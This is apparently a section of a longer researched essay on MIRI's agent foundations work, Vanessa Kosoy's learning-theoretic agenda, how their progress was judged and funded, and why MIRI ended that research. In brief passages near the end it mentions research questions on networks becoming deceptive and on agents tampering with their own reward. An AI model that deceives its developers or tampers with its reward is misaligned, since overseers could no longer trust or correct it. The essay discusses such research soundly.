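Kosoy applies this to the rule of maximising expected utility. Some theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey a few natural conditions must act as though following this rule, and critics often attack one of the conditions. Kosoy thinks this misses the point, because the theorems are only one piece of evidence for the rule and matter less than the large bodies of work that rely on it, such as control theory and game theory. She thinks critics would do better to produce a superior alternative, or a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one.

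From year to year, progress means stronger theorems under weaker assumptions. This can be hard to judge when a theorem relaxes one assumption but adds another, as Kosoy's second theorem about advisors did. A theorem can also support the framework around it. Kosoy wrote that the regret bounds in her master's thesis were important partly for "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach". In 2023 she listed extending those bounds to full reinforcement learning as a next step, and her 2025 paper with Appel did so for worlds with a limited number of states.

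Her agenda also contains a checklist for a prior that a real agent could use. It should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to describe the real world. An agent should be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis in reasonable time. If there are no traps, it should also be able to learn efficiently, with a good regret bound. The priors that theorists already understand each fail part of it:

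| | Favours simplicity | Rich enough | Good policies feasible to find | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's prior | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Priors over worlds with few states | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can check a new proposal against this list. Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn efficiently from a prior with all these properties, which would mean that engineers have reached the goal without a theorem.

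She eventually wants the theory to produce numbers. A theory of which facts an agent can learn, and how fast, could show whether an AI would receive enough information to learn human values in a practical length of time. No existing bound comes close to showing this. But she also expects the theory to help people who never calculate anything with it, just as the concepts of heat, work and entropy help someone reason informally about engines, and this benefit is very similar to deconfusion.

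### MIRI's criteria

For MIRI, progress means that people can think and speak coherently about a topic that used to confuse them, and that they can pass this ability on. Soares considered himself still confused about "optimization" and "aiming" because, if pressed to explain what he meant by them, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense.

He observed that machine learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after its main proponents had cleared up their own concepts, and he took this as evidence that understanding spreads. In his view, good scientists can tell when someone's ideas don't hold together. The rapid progress of AI in the same years could also explain why they began to take the risk seriously.

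This kind of success is hard to show to others. Soares complained that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, and that he knew of no venue in AI for announcing that one is a little less confused. He admitted that, for the moment, people had to discern the progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. In the same update he announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private, which he acknowledged would make the work harder for donors to judge. The policy also meant that outsiders could no longer test whether they could learn from the work.

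Kosoy's programme has a mixed record on MIRI's second test. Byrnes began *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* by saying that he had trouble understanding parts of her view, which he blamed partly on how she had explained it. Kosoy agrees that most of the programme's writing is technical and leaves readers confused about its purpose. She wrote her 2023 restatement partly because she was tired of repeatedly explaining that purpose in private.

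### Forecasting its own results

MIRI also tried to measure its progress with numbers. Each year, its researchers predicted how much they would achieve in each area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later gave themselves a mark on the same scale. In early 2018, MIRI published these figures along with Garrabrant's predictions for the rest of that year. The first number in each pair is the prediction and the second is the mark:

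| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Robust delegation | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | new area | | | 2 |
| Other | new area | | | 2 |

Six of the nine earlier predictions were exactly right, but MIRI warned that this table makes its predictions look more accurate than they were. "Robust delegation" combines most of three older categories: Vingean reflection (the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself), error tolerance and value specification. For 2016 MIRI had predicted marks of 1, 3 and 3 for these, and the actual marks were 4, 1 and 2. The three errors add up to six points, but the error in the combined category is only one point, because some predictions were too high and others too low.

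In the original five categories, 8 of MIRI's 15 predictions were right, and the errors add up to 14 points. Predicting a 3 every time would have given a total error of 17 points, so MIRI did only slightly better than a forecaster who knew nothing about its research.

The marks are open to question because Soares and Garrabrant were grading their own institute. They based each mark mainly on the year's most important results, and they counted work they had not yet written up. At best, the exercise tests whether researchers can predict their own later opinions. MIRI gave itself a 5 for its work on logical uncertainty and related problems in both 2015 and 2016, and outside experts were reading some of that work at about the same time.

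### What the outside experts thought

The experts were working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, including an early draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors". The fifth was about computer systems that reason about their own computations.

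Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, logical induction, was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

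They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One summary of their discussion was that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced the same amount in one to three years. The paper on self-reasoning systems was an exception, because its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews even though it proved theorems.

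The advisers also doubted that the research was relevant, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A commenter on *PSA*, a 2026 forum post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, thinks doubts about relevance are why theoretical research is now in a slump. Developers have built capable systems with computing power, data and trial and error, and it is hard to see where an abstract theory of intelligence fits in.

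Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It chose the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

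MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. But a group that had achieved nothing could defend itself the same way, and Open Philanthropy didn't see a better test.

MIRI (2016) replied that the reviews were generally negative and that most of the criticisms were reasonable, but that two of the papers the reviewers thought unlikely to lead anywhere had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that it had explained the papers badly, or that their importance was hard to judge from the text alone.

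A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had found no one else of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had a stronger case that the research might prove extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several others in the field. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years.

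The change of mind supports MIRI's claim that the earlier reviewers had missed something. But persuading an outsider took a complete theorem, which a stranger could check.

### What would count as success?

Critics and supporters may also have been judging MIRI against different goals. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sets out four arguments for the kind of research MIRI did, each with its own standard of success.

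The least ambitious argument is incidental utility, the claim that the research helps with some safety problems, even if other work would help more. For example, a better understanding of decision theory might reveal how a flawed decision procedure could cause an AI to fail. The deconfusion argument is that nobody has much hope of aligning advanced AI while the basic concepts remain confused. Clearer concepts might be enough even if they never lead to an exact theory.

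The other two arguments do require an exact theory. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification is the hope of building at least one such system from the ground up, and prediction is the hope of understanding any system that somebody might build:

$$\exists x\,P(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\forall x\,P(x)$$

Kosoy aims mostly at the first of these, since one capable agent backed by a proof might be enough. But she also wants a theory that could identify which systems are agents and what they want, which is closer to the second. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics, including Dewey, seemed to assume it was the goal.

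One objection to deconfusion is that too many steps separate a clearer concept from a safe machine. If 80 percent of a theory's conclusions survive each step, only about a third are still right after five steps. If 99 percent survive each step, 95 percent are still right after five. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise in this sense.

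Each step in Kosoy's proofs follows from the last, but this doesn't help if the theorems' assumptions fail in a real machine. Dewey made a similar point about AIXI, which is fully precise but doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Ngo objected to deconfusion on different grounds, arguing that machine learning research also makes people less confused, so MIRI's puzzles may not be the best way to do that.

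### Can more people speed it up?

If the world has little time to make AI safe, a research programme has an advantage if it can use more people. In 2018 Soares said MIRI's new, partly experimental research had this advantage because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with a rare type of mathematician.

He later argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in close to a quarter of the time. People with the vision to lead research tend to start their own new direction. He thought that Kosoy's programme overlapped with nobody else's, though Appel seemed to have sped it up. He had tried several ways to get research leaders to pursue the same direction together, and had failed.

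Soares illustrated the danger with a deliberately crude model in which every approach succeeds after exactly 30 years. In this model, starting new approaches doesn't bring the solution any sooner. That conclusion depends heavily on the fixed duration. If success were equally likely at any moment and took 30 years on average, ten people working separately could expect the first success after three years. Real research is probably somewhere in between, because an insight may come early but many results depend on earlier ones.

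Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her programme is different because it has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. She planned to put considerable effort into recruiting, and hoped that a prize announced by the organisation ALTER would attract researchers. She thought progress had been good for the hours put in, although most of the work remained.

Few people have joined either side so far. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of three people work full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, and lists six outputs from it for the year. Under agent foundations, it lists ten outputs and eight researchers, but doesn't estimate how many of them work on it full-time. Research on "tiling agents", which could modify themselves without losing their goals, has a separate entry with four outputs and between one and ten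 people, of whom only Demski is named. For comparison, the review estimates that more than a hundred people test what AI systems can do.

The lists of outputs are a poor guide to progress. The six outputs listed for Kosoy's agenda include a web page that collects forum posts, and the ten listed for agent foundations include Altair's essay about the nature of the field and a report on a fellowship.

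These figures are consistent with Kosoy's claim, which was only that more people could work in parallel if they joined. She says she still has more problems ready to be worked on than competent researchers to solve them. But if competent researchers are so scarce, her programme has much the same difficulty as MIRI, which also needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

Work that builds on other people's results is better evidence. Aryal and colleagues turned infra-Bayesianism into a working agent. On the other side, Wyeth and colleagues finished a proof about reflective oracles in 2025 that an earlier team had left incomplete in 2016. Researchers in either tradition seem to build on each other's work reasonably well once they have a theorem to start from. Soares's pessimism better fits the earlier stage, when people are still following their own intuitions about which theorem to look for.

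### Empty theorems and false clarity

A correct theorem can still answer the wrong question. Kosoy gives an example that shows how badly this can go. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however foolish, and define a utility function that rewards an agent only for following it:

$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in the history } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

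An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 in every possible world, so its regret is always zero, even if the agent is a program that ignores everything it observes. Proving that a system is optimal for some utility function therefore proves nothing about the system. Some researchers have concluded that it is impossible to work out what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees and looks for a definition that would exclude such artificial cases.

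Readers can at least show that a formal claim is false. One of Kosoy's conjectures in 2023 was about how far an agent's policy determines its utility function. A reader asked what would happen if a strange position in Go, which a winning player might never reach, were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed at once that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can change the value of whatever follows an action the agent never takes without changing its best policy.

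A feeling of clarity has no such safeguard. The people who said in 1998 that "we could just unplug it" presumably didn't feel confused. Soares's test of himself works only for confusions he can already sense. Agreement between colleagues helps less than it might, because they may share a mistake. Petillo observes that when colleagues disagree, questions without precise terms turn into "a clash of intuitions".

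The usual remedy is an experiment, and commenters on *PSA* argued about whether theorists can do without one. One conceded that theory without tests has a poor record but said that an experiment on a misaligned superintelligence would kill us. Another cited general relativity, which Einstein developed largely from abstract principles. But Einstein could also check his theory against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gave that figure without any adjustment. The nearest equivalent in agent foundations is the earlier list of properties that logical induction turned out to have.

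## Why did MIRI stop this research, and what became of both lines of work?

MIRI's research ended because its leaders lost hope in it, not because of an experiment or outside review. This happened in two stages. In December 2020 they gave up most of a secret, engineering-heavy programme they had begun in 2017. The older agent foundations research, which had produced logical induction and *Embedded Agency*, continued at MIRI until June 2024.

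### The secret programme of 2017 to 2020

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers over two years. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight, with a ninth about to start. It wanted engineers as well as mathematicians, because its new programme involved building software.

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares described the programme's aims but withheld the technical details. Most AI today learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. The resulting network works, but nobody has designed what goes on inside it. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein wanted a foundation for optimisation that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. They were not trying to match machine learning's speed, and Soares warned that their algorithms would not be sorting cat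 pictures any time soon. They also hoped to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that checks whether each operation receives the right kind of input. Soares regarded the programme as another way to pursue deconfusion. The researchers could build a system, see whether it behaved as they expected, and try again. The programme therefore included the experiments that critics thought MIRI's purely theoretical work lacked.

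In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually help with every basic alignment problem on their list. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, and that it was better to drop a slow project than to finish it after someone else had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.

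Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others began different experiments. Outsiders cannot judge which of Soares's three explanations is right because MIRI kept the work private.

### The research that continued

In 2020, a MIRI employee explained that the institute was scaling back only the directions it had started in 2017, after some readers thought it was giving up on agent foundations. MIRI was abandoning its own largest project, but in the same strategy update it named Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames," one theory from each of the two strategies, as its most interesting public work of the year.

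Cartesian frames address one of the questions in "Embedded Agency", namely where an agent ends and its world begins. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do and a column for each thing the rest of the world might do. Each cell contains the world that results. Suppose a robot can open or shut a window, and the day may be windy or calm. The table has four cells:

| | Windy | Calm |
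|---|---|---|
| Robot opens the window | Open window, wind | Open window, no wind |
| Robot shuts the window | Shut window, wind | Shut window, no wind |

The robot can make sure that the window is open, because every cell in the top row has an open window. It can't make sure that the air is calm, because no row has only calm cells. A theorist can also describe the same situation with the robot's arm as the agent and the rest of the robot as part of its surroundings, which gives a different table. So in Garrabrant's theory, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how someone chooses to divide up the situation.

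Demski also continued to publish. He picked out "Dutch-Booking CDT: Revised Argument" as a fairly large result in decision theory. It argues that someone can offer a causal decision theorist bets that are certain to lose money overall. He thought "Radical Probabilism", which explains the ideas behind logical induction, marked an important change of perspective.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting both research programmes on a smaller scale. When it announced a new leadership team, MIRI (2023) wrote that technical research, which it still supported, was "no longer our top priority". Malo Bourgon, its longest-serving member after Yudkowsky, became chief executive.

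In January 2024 Bourgon set out MIRI's new priorities. Its main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. It would support this by explaining the danger to the public. It would continue to fund research, but probably as a lower priority than either.

Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, half of them expected AGI within about nine years, and some had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than expected. The second was that MIRI had become slightly more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck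 Schumer opened by asking the participants how likely AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to work.

One MIRI member published a dissent alongside the announcement, arguing that research would remain MIRI's greatest strength in the medium to long term. They wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which would have given the team a role in the new strategy.

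Soares and Yudkowsky saw little room for such a role, because they thought humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. In their view, people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they are right, the choice between Kosoy's strategy and MIRI's matters much less, because neither group is capable enough to solve alignment.

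### The team leaves

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) opens with the institute's plans to persuade policymakers and the public that frontier AI development must stop. It also announces that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, had come to doubt as AI advanced that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

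MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds, which MIRI would administer. They rejected both options, but praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Discussions leading to the decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting took more. By 8 August he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding.

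MIRI could have paid a few theorists if its leaders had thought their work promising enough. Later that year, it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million in reserve, although it needed the reserve for its growing communications and policy teams.

### Failure, slowness or a change of purpose?

Soares described the 2017 programme as a failure, but nobody at MIRI has said the same of agent foundations. MIRI did not report that the team's theorems were wrong or that its work had stopped reducing the members' confusion. When a newsletter reader questioned the decision, a MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought its existence was "net-positive". The closest MIRI came to calling it a failure was Bourgon's statement in January 2024 that the whole field, including MIRI,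 had made little progress compared with what was needed.

There is much stronger evidence that MIRI's leaders found the research too slow. They gave this reason when they ended the 2017 programme and again when the agent foundations team left. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement depends on how much time is left as well as on the pace of the research. A theory that needs 20 more years of work is worth pursuing if AGI is 40 years away, but not if AGI is nine years away. MIRI could therefore have lost confidence in the team even if the team was working as fast as ever.

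The change of purpose explains why research in general lost its priority, but not why this team had to go, because MIRI continued to support other alignment research and was still paying for a small amount of technical work in-house at the end of 2025. The explanations also overlap, since MIRI turned to policy largely because its leaders thought research was too slow. Most plausibly, they first concluded that no research was likely to succeed in time, and then had too little confidence in agent foundations to make it one of the exceptions.

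### Would a pause need this research?

The reader who questioned the decision pointed out that pausing AI development only helps if someone uses the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on problems that have to be solved during a pause if it wants one. Even if the plan is for smarter humans to solve alignment, they would presumably benefit from earlier work.

The MIRI employee answered that projects can be valuable with or without a pause, and whether or not they involve alignment research, and that MIRI was open to good projects of every kind. MIRI expected to sponsor more alignment research in future. This position is consistent, but it means that lack of time cannot fully explain why MIRI stopped the research. A long enough pause would remove the time limit, so if the team's only fault was slowness, its work should have been an obvious choice for support in preparation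 for a pause. MIRI's leaders must also have doubted that agent foundations would succeed even with more time, or thought that other research would be a better use of that time.

The objection is stronger if a pause would be short. Suppose a theory needs 15 more years of work and AGI is nine years away. In year 5, governments agree to a pause that delays AGI by ten years, to year 19. A team that works throughout finishes in year 15, but one that starts from nothing when the pause begins finishes in year 20, a year too late. A real team would not start from nothing, because it could read the earlier papers. But agent foundations has many intuitions that nobody has formalised yet, and Soares's own example of Michael Faraday shows how hard such intuitions are to pass on.

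Another reader at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake and wrote an open letter against the decision, but never published it. After talking to the team, the reader concluded that they would be better off in an organisation devoted to their subject than in one that had lost hope in it, since they could raise their own money and choose their own problems. The reader was helping them look for a sponsor, but the team had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda. Someone else in the discussion doubted that the team needed a common agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation where researchers could each follow their own direction.

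### How much does this count against deconfusion?

The 2017 programme is harder for defenders of deconfusion to explain. In 2018 Soares expected the new approach to turn good engineers' work into progress efficiently. MIRI hired many more people, but within two years he had lost most of his hope in the approach. This suggests that adding experiments and engineers is not enough to make deconfusion fast.

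Secrecy may have been partly to blame. Demski wrote that MIRI's highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. His impression was that secrecy had slowed the research significantly, because people working in secret get less feedback, though he acknowledged that some at MIRI disagreed. It was also unclear to him how a secret discovery would have helped. The idea at MIRI was that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough. Secrecy also made it harder to pass any new understanding on to whoever would build AGI.

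The leaders' decision is also less informative because in 2020 they were just as pessimistic about most other proposals for aligning AI. People who expect nearly every approach to fail will abandon their own even if it is no worse than the rest. One forum commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the work MIRI had funded, but thought it a mistake to generalise to all of agent foundations, and had more hope for directions such as natural abstractions, which studies whether very different minds will arrive at the same concepts.

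Still, Soares and Yudkowsky invented much of this research, understood it as well as anyone, and had strong reasons to want it to succeed. Their loss of hope is good evidence that it was going slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method can work given enough time, or whether Kosoy's is faster. Kosoy also needs her guarantees before someone builds a dangerous AI.

At the end of 2025, a potential donor asked MIRI which of its past projects had been "home runs". An employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become central to discussions of agency. The same employee said an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it led to essentially nothing. These are an insider's opinions, given during a fundraiser and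 without a list of results. Influence on discussions of agency also falls short of MIRI's original aim of helping the people who build AGI.

### After MIRI

Demski decided to continue much as before, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main research programme is on tiling agents. He wants these agents to preserve certain properties, such as those that make them safe, even if everything else about them changes. He thinks the central difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose actions one can't predict in detail. Trust then has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of the other agent's goals.

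Demski has two uses in mind for tiling results. "AI-AI tiling" concerns when an AI system will want to preserve safety-relevant properties in itself and its successors, and "Human-AI tiling" concerns when people are justified in trusting an AI. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". Demski is working on the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. He also planned to keep clarifying concepts such as human values, because he still regards confusion as the bottleneck in AI safety.

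To pay for this, he set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters make monthly donations. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but said he would much rather be funded by many people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications. One supporter soon signed up at $500, and others urged him to add options of up to $10,000 a month. He also began to hold some of his research calls in public, to get the feedback he had missed at MIRI.

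The research has continued since the team ended. The 2025 survey of AI safety research still had a separate entry for tiling agents, and that year Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI years earlier, helped complete the proof about reflective oracles.

MIRI has grown since it turned to communications and policy. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and had roughly seven people working on communications. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the policy team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

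### Kosoy's laboratory

Kosoy now works with Appel at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In an undated appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy wrote that they had spent about $400,000 in the past year, roughly a fourteenth of what MIRI spent in 2024. The money came from several sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research
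- a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the money goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports MIRI
- MIRI itself

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their grants to Kosoy personally, not to the laboratory. Because CORAL has several funders, it depends less on one organisation's opinion of its work than the agent foundations team did. But the appeal raised nothing, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of finding a suitable researcher as one of the most likely reasons the project might fail.

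CORAL has three main areas of research. One is compositional learning theory, which studies how a learner can benefit from the fact that the world is built out of reusable parts. For example, suppose that objects differ in six ways, such as colour, shape and size, and that there are ten possibilities for each. A learner that treats every combination as new has

$$10^6=1{,}000{,}000$$

cases to learn. If each feature has its own separate effect, it needs to learn only $6\times10=60$ facts. Kosoy hopes that a theory of such savings might explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to rival algorithms that come with guarantees.

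The second area is metacognitive agents, which learn about computation by running programs. Kosoy expects this work to cover logical uncertainty and self-improvement, two problems MIRI had spent years on. The third area is how several agents behave together, where she wants to use infra-Bayesianism to avoid the grain of truth problem.

In early 2024 she also lectured on her agenda to students in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and later put the recordings online. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised a separate recorded course on statistical learning theory, with homework, for people who want to do this kind of research. Donors can support such researchers through the ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, which operates under the legal and financial umbrella of another charity.

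The agenda's most productive recent year was 2025, with "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making", "Ambiguous Online Learning" and "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism". In 2026, Aryal and colleagues produced the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent.

### Learning theory with different aims

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now funds learning theory on a much larger scale. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with support from other governments, charities and AI companies. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, totalling £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant is about £450,000, more than CORAL spent in a year. ARIA supports both CORAL and the Alignment Project.

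The three projects AISI chose as examples have little in common with Kosoy's. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing an AI with as little agency as possible that proposes and checks hypotheses. A group of economists is applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which should make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces.

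Most of the questions in *Learning Theory*, AISI's list of problems for researchers to solve, also start from today's neural networks. They include why two training runs of the same network sometimes produce different behaviour, which choices by developers make a network more likely to become deceptive, and whether developers could detect that change early enough to intervene. Kosoy's theorems don't mention neural networks or their training, because she first wants to know what any agent could guarantee, whereas AISI needs results that engineers can apply to the systems they already have.

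The two programmes overlap in some of AISI's more theoretical problems. One is to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent plan efficiently. This is close to Kosoy's requirement of strong feasibility, and AISI cites her proposals for meeting it. But AISI wants the resulting guarantees to apply to agents that can run on the largest computers now used for AI, not just to theoretical models.

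Another problem AISI takes from Kosoy is to find an algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if the world contains traps and lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. Her two-button panel example shows that no algorithm can do this for every set of possible worlds, so a solution must restrict the worlds, give the agent an advisor, or compare the agent with a less demanding benchmark than the best policy.

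AISI also asks for a model of an agent that is part of its world and doesn't tamper with its own reward. It cites both "Embedded Agency" and Kosoy and Appel's physicalism as starting points. Researchers from either tradition could have proposed work on this, but AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.
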